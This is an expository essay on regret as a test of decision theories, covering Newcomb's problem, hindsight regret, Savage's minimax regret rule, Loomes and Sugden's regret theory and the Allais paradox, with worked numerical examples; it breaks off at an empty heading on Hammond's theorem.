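# Regret as a test of decision theories: learning new facts and having a bad policy

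## What regret is, and which decision theories it is used to judge

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know for certain what her options will lead to. Philosophers disagree about the right rule, and one test of a rule is whether people who follow it will regret their choices, that is, wish by their own standards that they had chosen otherwise. Such regret seems to count against the rule, though whether it does depends largely on the kind of regret.

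Suppose a woman is buying a train ticket to a business meeting. A fixed ticket costs $40 and is valid for one train, while a flexible ticket costs $60 and is valid for any train. She buys the fixed ticket, but the client then moves the meeting and she has to pay $90 at the station for a new one. She may regret her choice because of this news. She could also have regretted it before the client called, if she had noticed that her calculation left out the price of a second ticket, which she already knew. Or she may regret her policy of always buying fixed tickets, because her clients know about it and give their best appointments, which come up at short notice, to people who can change their plans.

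In everyday talk, people also use "regret" for a feeling, a judgement and a quantity without distinguishing them. Coricelli, Dolan and Sirigu (2007) describe the feeling as an emotion that accompanies a decision that turns out badly, and that typically arises when a person compares what she got with the better outcome of an option she turned down. (If every train that day runs late, she feels disappointment rather than regret, because no other ticket would have helped.) The judgement is that another option was better. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's wording, "how much better if it had been otherwise", and adds that philosophers usually mean regret about one's own actions, not regret about an election or a tornado. The quantity is the shortfall, which is what the best available option would have yielded minus what the chosen option yielded.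 The fixed ticket ended up costing $130 and the flexible one would have cost $60, so the shortfall is $70.

A person can do worse than they would have by choosing differently, yet feel no regret. *The involvement of the orbitofrontal cortex in the experience of regret* (Coricelli 2004) describes a gambling experiment in which healthy subjects reported regret and made later choices that reduced it, while patients with lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, reported none. A patient who picked the gamble that paid less still lost as much as anyone else who picked it.

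The judgement is not always self-criticism, either. McQueen argues that people should resist regretting a decision if the reasons they had at the time supported it. In one of his examples, Sam, who loves new food, tries an exotic dish and gets sick. She has nothing to reproach herself with. In another, David knows that drink makes him tedious but orders a strong cocktail on a first date anyway, and he should accept his regret. Both would have done better to order something else, but only David decided badly. The arguments about decision theories concern the judgement and the shortfall, so from here on "regret" means one of those, not the feeling alone.

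### Utility, credence and expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to derive these numbers from a person's preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. So one of a person's shortfalls in utility can meaningfully be called twice as large as another, but comparing shortfalls between people would need further assumptions.

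A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability. Let the traveller lose one unit of utility for each dollar she spends, and let her credence that the meeting will move be 0.2. Then:

- fixed ticket: 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−130) = −58
- flexible ticket: −60 whatever happens

The fixed ticket is slightly better. Now suppose the client's assistant asks for the traveller's mobile number. She thinks such a request has a probability of 0.5 if the meeting is about to move and 0.125 if it is not. Updating means changing one's credences in response to evidence by the rule of conditional probability. The new credence in a proposition is the old credence in the proposition and the evidence together, divided by the old credence in the evidence. Her old credence in "request and move"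 was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and in "request and no move" it was 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. Her new credence that the meeting will move is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. The fixed ticket now has an expected utility of −85, and the flexible one −60. If the request comes after she has bought the fixed ticket, she will wish she had bought the flexible one, even though she chose correctly given what she knew.

### Causal, evidential and policy-based theories

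Nobody disputes which probabilities to use in the traveller's calculation, because her purchase has no bearing on whether the meeting moves. The choice of probabilities is harder when the act and the state of the world are correlated. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in either case she will have had more fun if she did not study. Her mistake is to treat whether she passes as already settled. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. When she weights the outcomes by these probabilities, studying has the higher expected utility (0.1 against −0.6, using the textbook's utilities).

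Studying causes a pass and is also evidence of one, so the student's case cannot distinguish between the two oldest rival theories. They disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to her. This is the act with the highest expected utility when each outcome's utility is weighted by her credence in that outcome conditional on her performing the act.

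Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects she expects to be best. When she compares acts, she keeps the same credences about anything she cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of good outcomes, with efficacious acts, which cause them.

Policy-based theories evaluate the agent's rule or decision procedure rather than the single act. A policy is a rule that fixes what she does in each situation she may face. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best outcome. She counts everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it. Under updateless decision theory, which goes back to proposals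 Wei Dai made in 2009, she picks the policy that looks best before she observes anything and then keeps to it. The two theories are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares whole policies.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for telling these theories apart is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and he is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. He put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

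| | He expected one box | He expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem depends on several assumptions, which Neal (2026) sets out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, so no influence runs backwards in time. The predictor fills the box before the agent has time to think; otherwise her thinking might affect the prediction, and the conflict between CDT and EDT could disappear. She cares only about the money, and she plays once, with no reputation to build. Nothing she knows about herself should change her confidence that the prediction matches what she ends up doing, even if she notices halfway through deliberating that she is leaning towards one box.

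With dollars standing for utilities, the evidential values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. One-boxing has the higher evidential value as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. This threshold is low enough that ordinary statistical methods might produce a genuine Newcomb's problem, as Neal claims.

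The argument for taking two boxes does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the closed box. Her choice cannot change what is there, so under CDT she uses the same p for both options. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which means it is better in every state of the world. The student with the exam also appealed to dominance, but her argument failed because she could influence whether she passed.

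*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with the example of a friend who has seen inside the closed box and can signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without waiting for the signal. One-boxers reply that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and almost everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. The textbook gives the two-boxer's answer, which is that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class did not make them rich.

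For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares also arrive at $990,000 and $11,000, but by different reasoning. The agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer. An accurate model of her procedure would then give a different answer too, so the contents of the box would change. FDT and EDT disagree in a case about smoking. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. An agent who follows FDT smokes, because the lesion does not form by predicting her decision. An agent who follows CDT also smokes.

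According to Neal, fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem have not produced a consensus. Regret is part of the reason, because each side can point to regret in the other. A one-boxer who finds the million could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. A two-boxer has taken all the money that was there, though she may well wish she had been a one-boxer.

### Kinds of regret

Kinds of regret differ in what changed between the choice and the regret, and in whether the agent regrets her act or her policy.

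| Kind | What has changed since the choice | What she regrets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight regret | She has learned new facts | The act | The client moves the meeting |
| Reflective regret | She has thought again, with no new facts | The act | She had left the second ticket out of her sum |
| Regret at an unratifiable choice | She has become sure of what she is choosing | The act | She hides from someone who is good at guessing her hiding places |
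| Policy regret | Possibly nothing | The policy | Clients who know she buys fixed tickets offer her worse appointments |

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure she will choose it. Hiding in the cellar, as in the table, is not ratifiable because the surer she is that she will hide there, the surer she is that the searcher will look there.

Foreseeable regret is regret that the agent can predict, before choosing, that she will feel about a particular option. It has no row of its own in the table because it can have any of the causes listed there. The traveller knew that she had a probability of about 0.2 of regretting the fixed ticket, but she could not predict that she would regret it.

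Policy regret is the shortfall from not having had a different policy, counting how the world would have responded to that policy. It is easy to confuse with regret about a whole course of life. McQueen describes Kim, a 48-year-old banker who wishes she had spent the last thirty years as an environmental campaigner. Kim regrets a long run of separate decisions, and she judges them by values she did not hold when she made them. Policy regret requires no change of values, and a person can suffer it over a single decision about two boxes, made in an afternoon.

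### Avoiding regret and judging theories by it

People often choose so as to avoid regret. Coricelli and colleagues report that Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded modern portfolio theory, admitted to hedging away from the extremes with his own pension to spare himself later regret, though he knew this was less than optimal. Some economic models represent this behavior by subtracting from an outcome's utility an amount that grows with how much better the rejected option did. Under another approach, the minimax regret rule, the agent picks the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. In all of these cases, the agent herself weighs regret when she decides.

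In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and he examines whether followers of EDT and CDT can satisfy this maxim. The test does not require those followers to feel regret, dread it or give it any weight when deciding. They maximise expected utility as their theory defines it, and the philosopher checks whether they can predict that they will later rank the options differently.

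Anyone who judges agents by their regret also has to say what the comparison holds fixed. Researchers who study multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, commonly require that the average regret per round shrink towards zero. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent who earns more can also have more regret. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the one-box option. Her expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, and her regret is p²/4. Both rise with p. An agent certain to one-box expects 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while an agent certain to two-box expects 1/4 and has no regret. Regret here is measured against what each agent could have taken from the boxes as they stood, so it doesn't count the money missing from the two-boxer's boxes because of what she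 was going to do.

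## Regret caused by learning new facts

Hindsight regret comes from facts that the agent learns after she has chosen. Its size is her shortfall in the state the world turned out to be in. If u(a, s) is the utility of option a in state s, and M(s) is the highest utility that any option yields in s, then:

regret of a in s = M(s) − u(a, s)

This number is never negative, and it is zero when the agent picked the best option for the state she was in.

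*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno 2021) gives an example with three options and three states. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility, and the number in brackets after each payoff is the regret.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | $10 (0) | $10 (20) | $2 (5) |
| Second option | $1 (9) | $30 (0) | $1 (6) |
| Third option | $4 (6) | $18 (12) | $7 (0) |

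Someone who picks the first option in state 2 gets $10 when she could have had $30, so her regret is 20. That shortfall exists even if she never learns of it. If she learns only how much money she received, she cannot tell whether she is in state 1, where her choice was the best one, or in state 2, where it was the worst. Bonanno therefore counts her as regretting her choice only if she knows that another option would have been better. She can know this without knowing the exact state. If she picks the second option and gets $1, she must be in state 1 or state 3, and both of the other options pay more than $1 in each.

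### Jackson's drug case

A choice can be right even though the agent is certain to regret it in hindsight. The standard example comes from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991). Jill, a doctor, can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug A would relieve his condition without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which. Let the partial cure have a utility of 90, the full cure 100 and death 0.

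| | B cures, C kills (0.5) | C cures, B kills (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Jill should clearly give drug A. But in either state, one of the other drugs would have cured John completely, so she knows before prescribing A that her hindsight regret will be exactly 10.

Jackson defends consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best. By that standard, Jill knows that drug A is the wrong treatment, although it is the only one a responsible doctor would prescribe. Jackson takes the case to show that people should go by expected value instead. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who retells the story, argues that switching to expected utility does not answer a different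 complaint, that utilitarianism is too impractical to follow. Jill can follow it easily in this case, because her calculation takes only three lines.

She is sure that some other drug would be better, but she can only prescribe B or C, not "whichever drug would be better". If she switched from A to B, she would have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 90, which is an average loss of 40.

### What an agent can expect from later news

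Jill's position follows from a general result about expected utility. Suppose that the states do not depend on the act, so that the agent's credence P(s) in each state s is the same whichever option she considers. Suppose also that she will later learn exactly one of several possible pieces of news, and that she will update on it. The present expected utility of option a is:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

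If she learns the news e, her credence in s becomes P(s and e) / P(e), and the option's expected utility becomes:

Vₑ(a) = Σₛ [P(s and e) / P(e)] u(a, s)

She does not yet know which news will arrive. To find what she should expect this later value to be, she weights each possible Vₑ(a) by the probability of the news e and adds up the results:

Σₑ P(e) Vₑ(a) = Σₑ Σₛ P(s and e) u(a, s) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s) = V(a)

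In the first step, P(e) cancels. In the second, the probabilities of "s and e" for all the possible pieces of news add up to P(s), because exactly one piece of news will arrive. So an option's present expected utility equals the expectation of its later expected utility.

The traveller with the train ticket can serve as a check. Before she hears from the client's assistant, the fixed ticket has an expected utility of −58. With probability 0.2 the assistant will ask for her mobile number, and the ticket's expected utility will fall to −85. With probability 0.8 the assistant won't ask, her credence that the meeting will move will drop to 0.125, and the ticket's expected utility will rise to −51.25. The average is 0.2 × (−85) + 0.8 × (−51.25) = −58, which equals the ticket's original expected utility.

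Suppose that a has the highest expected utility, and let b be any other option. The agent should expect the new facts to put b ahead of a by V(b) − V(a), which is zero or less. So she cannot expect any particular alternative to prove better than the option she rightly chose, but she can still be sure that one of them will. In Jill's case, drugs B and C each have an expected later utility of 50, but the better of the two is certain to be worth 100.

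"Expect" here refers to an average, so an agent can be nearly certain that a particular alternative will prove better even though its expected utility is lower. Suppose insuring a house lowers the owner's utility by one unit, a fire would lower an uninsured owner's utility by 200 units, and the probability of a fire is 0.01. Insurance has an expected utility of −1, and going without has −2. The owner who buys insurance is 99% sure that she would have done better without it. Going without would have left her only one unit better off if there was no fire, but 199 units worse off if there was.

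The proof assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same, that she updates correctly, and that her act is not evidence about the state. The last assumption fails in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius turns the result into a requirement on rational agents, which he calls Desire Reflection. Roughly, their current preferences should agree with the preferences they expect to have later.

### Minimising expected regret

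Suppose an agent decides to keep her average hindsight regret as low as possible. It turns out that she'll choose exactly as if she were maximising expected utility. The expected regret of option a is:

Σₛ P(s) [M(s) − u(a, s)] = Σₛ P(s) M(s) − V(a)

The first term on the right is the average of the best payoffs in each state. It is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest V(a). For Jill the first term is 100, and the expected regret is 10 for drug A and 50 each for drugs B and C. For the traveller the first term is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−60) = −44, so the expected regret is 14 for the fixed ticket and 16 for the flexible one. The fixed ticket is better by two units, as before.

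Jill's expected regret of 10 is also the most utility she should give up for a test that settles which drug cures John. With the test, she would give him that drug and gain 100 instead of 90. In general, the lowest expected regret available to an agent equals the most utility she should give up to learn the state before choosing.

In *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) obtain the same result for choices between two lotteries. Their agent compares the lotteries outcome by outcome, applies a function to each difference in utility, and averages the values. If the function is linear, she ranks the lotteries by expected utility.

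All of this again requires the probabilities of the states to be the same for every option. In Newcomb's problem they differ for an evidential decision theorist, who takes one box even though one-boxers always have a hindsight regret of $1,000 and two-boxers have none. Where the probabilities are the same, regret can change an agent's choice only if she does something other than average it. She might ignore the probabilities, as in Savage's minimax regret rule, or give large regrets more than proportional weight, as in the regret theory of Loomes and Sugden and of Bell.

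### Savage's minimax regret rule

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule, under which an agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule is for agents who cannot assign probabilities to the states of the world. Several theorists have since derived it from axioms, starting with John Milnor in 1954.

In Bonanno's example the largest regrets for the three options are 20, 9 and 12, so the agent picks the second option, even though it pays only $1 in two of the three states. If she wanted to avoid a low payoff, she would take the third option, which never pays less than $4. But Savage's rule is cautious about missing a much better payoff, and the largest payoff she could miss is the $30.

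In the drug case the rule correctly selects drug A, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 100 for each of the others. But the rule would still select drug A if Jill became 99% sure that drug B was the cure, even though the expected utility of drug B would then be 99. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, makes the general point that the rule is reasonable when the agent has no probabilities for the outcomes but inferior when she does, since a very unlikely outcome can then influence her choice too much.

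A more common objection concerns the set of options the agent can choose from. Suppose there are two states. Option a yields 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while option b yields 4 and 5. Later the agent discovers she could also choose option c, which yields 0 and 9.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| b | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
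| c | 0 | 9 | | 10 |

Without c, the best payoffs are 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Option a can fall short by at most 5 and option b by at most 6, so the agent picks a. Adding c raises the best payoff in state 2 to 9. Option a can now fall short by 9, while b's largest regret is still 6, in state 1, so she switches to b. Adding c has reversed her choice between a and b, even though their payoffs have not changed, she doesn't want c, and its presence gives her no information about which state she is in.

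Defenders of the rule deny that c is irrelevant. Adding c increases the amount an agent misses out on by choosing a in state 2 from 5 to 9. If she cares about how far she falls short of what she could have had, a has become a worse option, and she has a reason to switch. Defenders can also point out that the other rules for agents without probabilities have problems. An agent who picks the option with the best worst payoff will prefer a sure payoff of 1 to an option that yields 0 in one state and 100 in the other, so she gives up a possible gain of 99 to avoid a possible loss of 1. An agent who treats all states as equally probable has to decide how to count them. If she starts with "rain" and "no rain" and then splits "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain", the probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

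These replies have some force for an agent who is truly ignorant. They matter less for the dispute between causal, evidential and policy-based theories, whose followers normally have credences. If an agent has credences about states that do not depend on her act, she can average her regrets, and c then raises the expected regret of a and b by the same amount, so it does not change how she ranks them.

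The agent's choice can also depend on what she will find out afterwards. Bonanno applies the minimax regret rule to someone who will learn only her own payoff, and who therefore feels no regret unless she knows she could have done better. The largest regrets in his example are now 5, 9 and 12, so she picks the first option instead of the second. This is because if she gets $10 in state 2, she will never know that she missed $30, even though she did.

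Experiments suggest that people do something similar. Zeelenberg and his co-workers offered people a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble that were equally attractive. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Those who would also learn the safer gamble's result, whatever they chose, tended to choose the safer gamble, while those who would always learn the riskier gamble's result chose the riskier one more often. Both groups tended to avoid learning the result of a gamble they had turned down. Choosing this way reduces the regret people feel but not their shortfalls. In game theory, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) similarly find that predictions about players who dislike regret depend on what the players know when the game ends.

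### Regret theory

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, published versions of regret theory in 1982. Unlike Savage's rule, regret theory uses probabilities. An agent comparing two options looks at the difference in their utilities in each state. She expects to regret her choice in states where the other option does better, and to rejoice in states where it does worse. Large differences get more than proportional weight, so missing out by 2 is more than twice as bad as missing out by 1. This section uses the square of the difference as the weight, to keep the arithmetic simple.

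Suppose there are three equally likely states and three options.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Y beats X by 1 in each of the first two states, and X beats Y by 2 in the third. The agent squares these differences, which gives Y a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and X a total of 4, so she prefers X to Y. Z beats Y by 1 in states 1 and 3, but Y beats Z by 2 in state 2, so she prefers Y to Z. X beats Z by 1 in states 2 and 3, but Z beats X by 2 in state 1, so she prefers Z to X, which makes her preferences cyclic.

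A trader could exploit her. If she starts with Z, she will pay a little to exchange it for Y, a little more to exchange Y for X, and a little more to exchange X for Z. She is then back where she started but has paid three times. This is strange because each option gives her a 1/3 chance each of 1, 2 and 3. If she only cared about how much she gets and how likely she is to get it, she would be indifferent between them.

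The circle arises because the payoffs of all three options depend on the same states. If a separate die decided each option's payoff, the differences would cancel and regret theory would rank the three as equal. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that the theory is guaranteed to avoid circular preferences among independent lotteries if and only if the function that turns a difference d into regret has the form b(aᵈ − 1), for suitable constants a and b.

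One reply to the objection is that the agent's preferences aren't cyclic. If she chooses X and state 1 occurs, she gets 1 either way, but she could have had 2 if the alternative was Y and 3 if it was Z. If she minds missing out, these are different outcomes, so "X" names a different prospect in each comparison. She might also recognize the trader's plan and treat the whole series of exchanges as a single choice among three options. Loomes and Sugden write that if someone does experience regret, "we cannot see how he can be deemed irrational" for consistently taking it into account.

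This is a good defence of people who want to avoid a painful feeling. But if regret is a feeling that an option may cause, it belongs in the description of the outcome, like any other pain. "1, and miserable about the 3" can have a lower utility than "1, and content", and the agent can then maximise expected utility as usual. The argument doesn't show that a shortfall she doesn't feel gives her a reason to choose differently.

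There is also evidence for regret theory as a description of how people choose. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that regret can produce this pattern, but only if the agent regrets getting nothing instead of $5 million more than it regrets two smaller losses combined, getting nothing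 instead of $1 million and getting $1 million instead of $5 million.

This explanation doesn't account for how the layout of the lotteries affects people's choices, though. When experimenters lay out the lotteries so that people can see the 89% part that both options in each choice share, most people choose as expected utility theory requires. The regret formula gives the same answer for both layouts, so Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan infer that these people were not using it.

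Zeelenberg thinks it can be rational to take future regret into account, but only for people who are choosing for themselves and predict their regret accurately. He draws on the psychologists Frisch and Jones, who call a decision accurate when the same things influence both the decision and the experience afterwards. The evidence on whether people predict their regret accurately is mixed. People tend to overestimate how strong their future emotions will be and how long they will last, but in two studies of regret over decisions, people's predictions closely matched what they felt. Avoiding regret can also be expensive. In another experiment, shoppers who had thought about how they would feel after a wrong decision were more likely to buy a well-known brand at a higher price.

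The restriction to one's own choices rules out Jill's regret, because John will live with the result of her prescription. Zeelenberg cites the view of Hershey and Baron that people who decide for others should ignore their own regrets. Even if Jill would feel terrible about missing the full cure, that is no reason to give John a drug that may kill him.

### Regretting the outcome and reproaching oneself

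Jill may well wish that she had given John the drug that cures, but it would be odd for her to blame herself for not giving it. In a later paper, *Regret, recrimination and rationality* (1985), Sugden distinguished regretting how things turned out from reproaching oneself for a poor decision. Psychologists have adopted a similar division. *Regret in Decision Making*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, presents a theory on which the two core components of regret over a decision are a comparison of the outcome with others and a feeling of self-blame for having chosen badly.

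Someone can regret their own act in hindsight without having grounds for self-reproach. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver may wish he had taken another road, and things would have gone better if he had, but he had no reason to take one. In the drug case, the size of the hindsight regret and the grounds for self-reproach vary independently.

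| What Jill does | What happens | Hindsight regret | Grounds for self-reproach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives drug A | John improves | 10 | None |
| Gives drug B on a guess | John is fully cured | 0 | She risked his life for a small gain |
| Gives drug B on a guess | John dies | 100 | She risked his life for a small gain |

When Jill guesses right, she has no hindsight regret, even though she made a terrible decision. It was just as bad as it would have been if John had died, because she knew the same things and ran the same risk either way.

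Sugden used self-reproach to defend regret theory. According to Zeelenberg's account of the argument, traditional theories assume that people have complete preferences, so that for any two options they either prefer one or are indifferent. Sugden replied that real people often have no settled preference, which makes their choices hard to make and justify. They are then likely to take a bad outcome as a sign that they chose wrongly. They can foresee this self-reproach and make choices that avoid it. Regret theory describes regularities that arise, in Sugden's words, "because people sometimes don't know how they should choose". A critic who calls such people irrational would have to show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

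The argument applies only to a limited range of cases. A person deserves reproach for making a poor decision, so something other than the reproach has to make the decision poor. If expected utility already settles which option is best, as it does for Jill, she can avoid justified reproach by taking that option, and her fear of blame doesn't affect the calculation. Anticipated reproach can only make a difference when a person's preferences and credences don't settle the choice. Even then, if no option is better than the others, it isn't clear what she would deserve blame for.

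### Hindsight regret as evidence about a decision

A single hindsight regret shows that another option would have paid more, but not that the agent should have taken it. Nor does a lack of regret show that she chose well. A long run of regrets is more informative. The traveller thinks each meeting has a 0.2 chance of moving, so if she keeps buying fixed tickets, she should expect to lose $70 on about one trip in five, an average regret of $14 a trip. If clients move 25 of her next 50 meetings, her average regret will be $35. That difference is too large to attribute to bad luck, so she should raise her credence that meetings will move and start buying flexible tickets. Her earlier purchases may still have been reasonable, given what she knew then.

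Regret can prompt people to learn from new facts. Zeelenberg argues that it is irrational to let past regret influence a decision, since only future outcomes should matter, but that the influence can still be useful because people remember painful mistakes better and try to avoid repeating them. In an experiment by Zeelenberg and Beattie, people proposed how to divide a sum of money with another player, then learned how much less they could have offered. Those who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 guilders too much, and they made lower offers to the next player. If the smallest offer the first player would accept was a fair guide to what the second would accept, that information justified the lower offers, rather than the regret.

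Regret can also mislead. The psychologist Taylor had people play managers of a trucking company who chose between a bridge and a tunnel for each delivery. Whichever route they chose, half of their deliveries were late. After a late delivery, some heard that the other route would have been on time, and others heard that it had delays too. When Taylor later asked how often the delays had happened, people overestimated the delays they could have avoided and underestimated the ones they could not. Someone who judges her decisions by the regrets she remembers will therefore tend to think she chose the wrong route more often than she did.

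Hindsight regret is equally weak evidence against a decision theory. Jill's choice neither affects which drug is the cure nor provides evidence about it, and nobody has predicted what she will prescribe. Causal, evidential and policy-based theories all recommend drug A, and all leave her with a regret of 10. She could avoid it only with information she lacks or a lucky guess. A critic who wants to use regret to argue for one of these theories over another needs a case where missing information is not the only cause of the regret.

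## Regret after thinking again, with no new facts

A person can come to regret a choice even if she has learned nothing new since she made it. She may find a mistake in her arithmetic, or notice that two of her choices conflict. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2001) proposes a definition of rationality based on this kind of regret, in which an action is rational for a person if she does not regret it when someone takes her through an analysis of her decision that contains no new information.

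Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the common practice in economics of defining rationality by behaviour alone. In 1954 Savage published a set of axioms that a person's choices satisfy if she maximises expected utility for some credences and utilities, and many economists count anyone who satisfies them as rational. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this standard is too easy to meet, because someone could choose her credences at random, maximise expected utility with them, and never break an axiom. So a definition of rationality has to consider how people reason about their choices as well as what they choose.

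In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) compares regret with embarrassment to explain why regret caused by new facts doesn't make a decision irrational. A decision should embarrass someone only if she feels she could have known better. If regret caused by new facts did count, Jill would be irrational to give John drug A, because she is certain to regret it once she learns which drug was the cure.

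For the same reason, Gilboa leaves out analyses that the person could not have carried out when she chose. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that if the rules of chess guarantee that every game ends, then either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody has worked out which. A player who hears about the proof has no reason to be embarrassed by her past games. Framing effects are different. They occur when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words. Gilboa has taught many classes in which students showed such effects, and none tried to defend their choices.

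The analysis must also consider what the person is able to do. Suppose a woman decides to leave a party at ten but stays until two, as she always does, because she cannot bring herself to go. She was mistaken to plan on leaving at ten, but by Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition, staying need not be irrational, because she was never really able to leave.

### Savage's car buyer and the Allais paradox

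Savage gave an example of regret without new facts. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if the car were already his. He is sure that he wouldn't, so he sees that he has made a mistake. He has noticed that "a slightly more expensive car" and "a $93.85 radio" describe the same purchase, but he has learned nothing new about cars, radios or his bank balance.

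When Allais showed Savage the puzzle about a sure prize and a small chance of a larger one, Savage gave the popular answers, which break the axioms of his own theory. He later changed his mind. Explaining the change, he wrote that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be mistaken, but that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". He set out the puzzle as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and prizes half the size of those given earlier.

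| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people pick gamble 1 over gamble 2 in the first choice, and gamble 4 over gamble 3 in the second. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person picks, so they seem to give her no reason to prefer one gamble to the other. If she ignores those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. She should therefore pick either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

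This argument relies on the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is.

The table shows that one of the two preferences has to change, but not which one. Savage decided by asking himself whether he would prefer $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 if he knew that his ticket was one of the first eleven. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. A bolder person could have kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Similarly, the car buyer could decide that $93.85 is a fair price for a radio after all.

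Someone can also look at the table and stick with the popular answers. They can argue that drawing ticket 1 is worse in gamble 2 than in gamble 4. In gamble 2 it is the only ticket that pays nothing, and its holder turned down a certain fortune. In gamble 4, 90 of the 100 tickets pay nothing. On this view the prize on the other 89 tickets matters, and Savage was wrong to ignore it.

### Hammond's theorem

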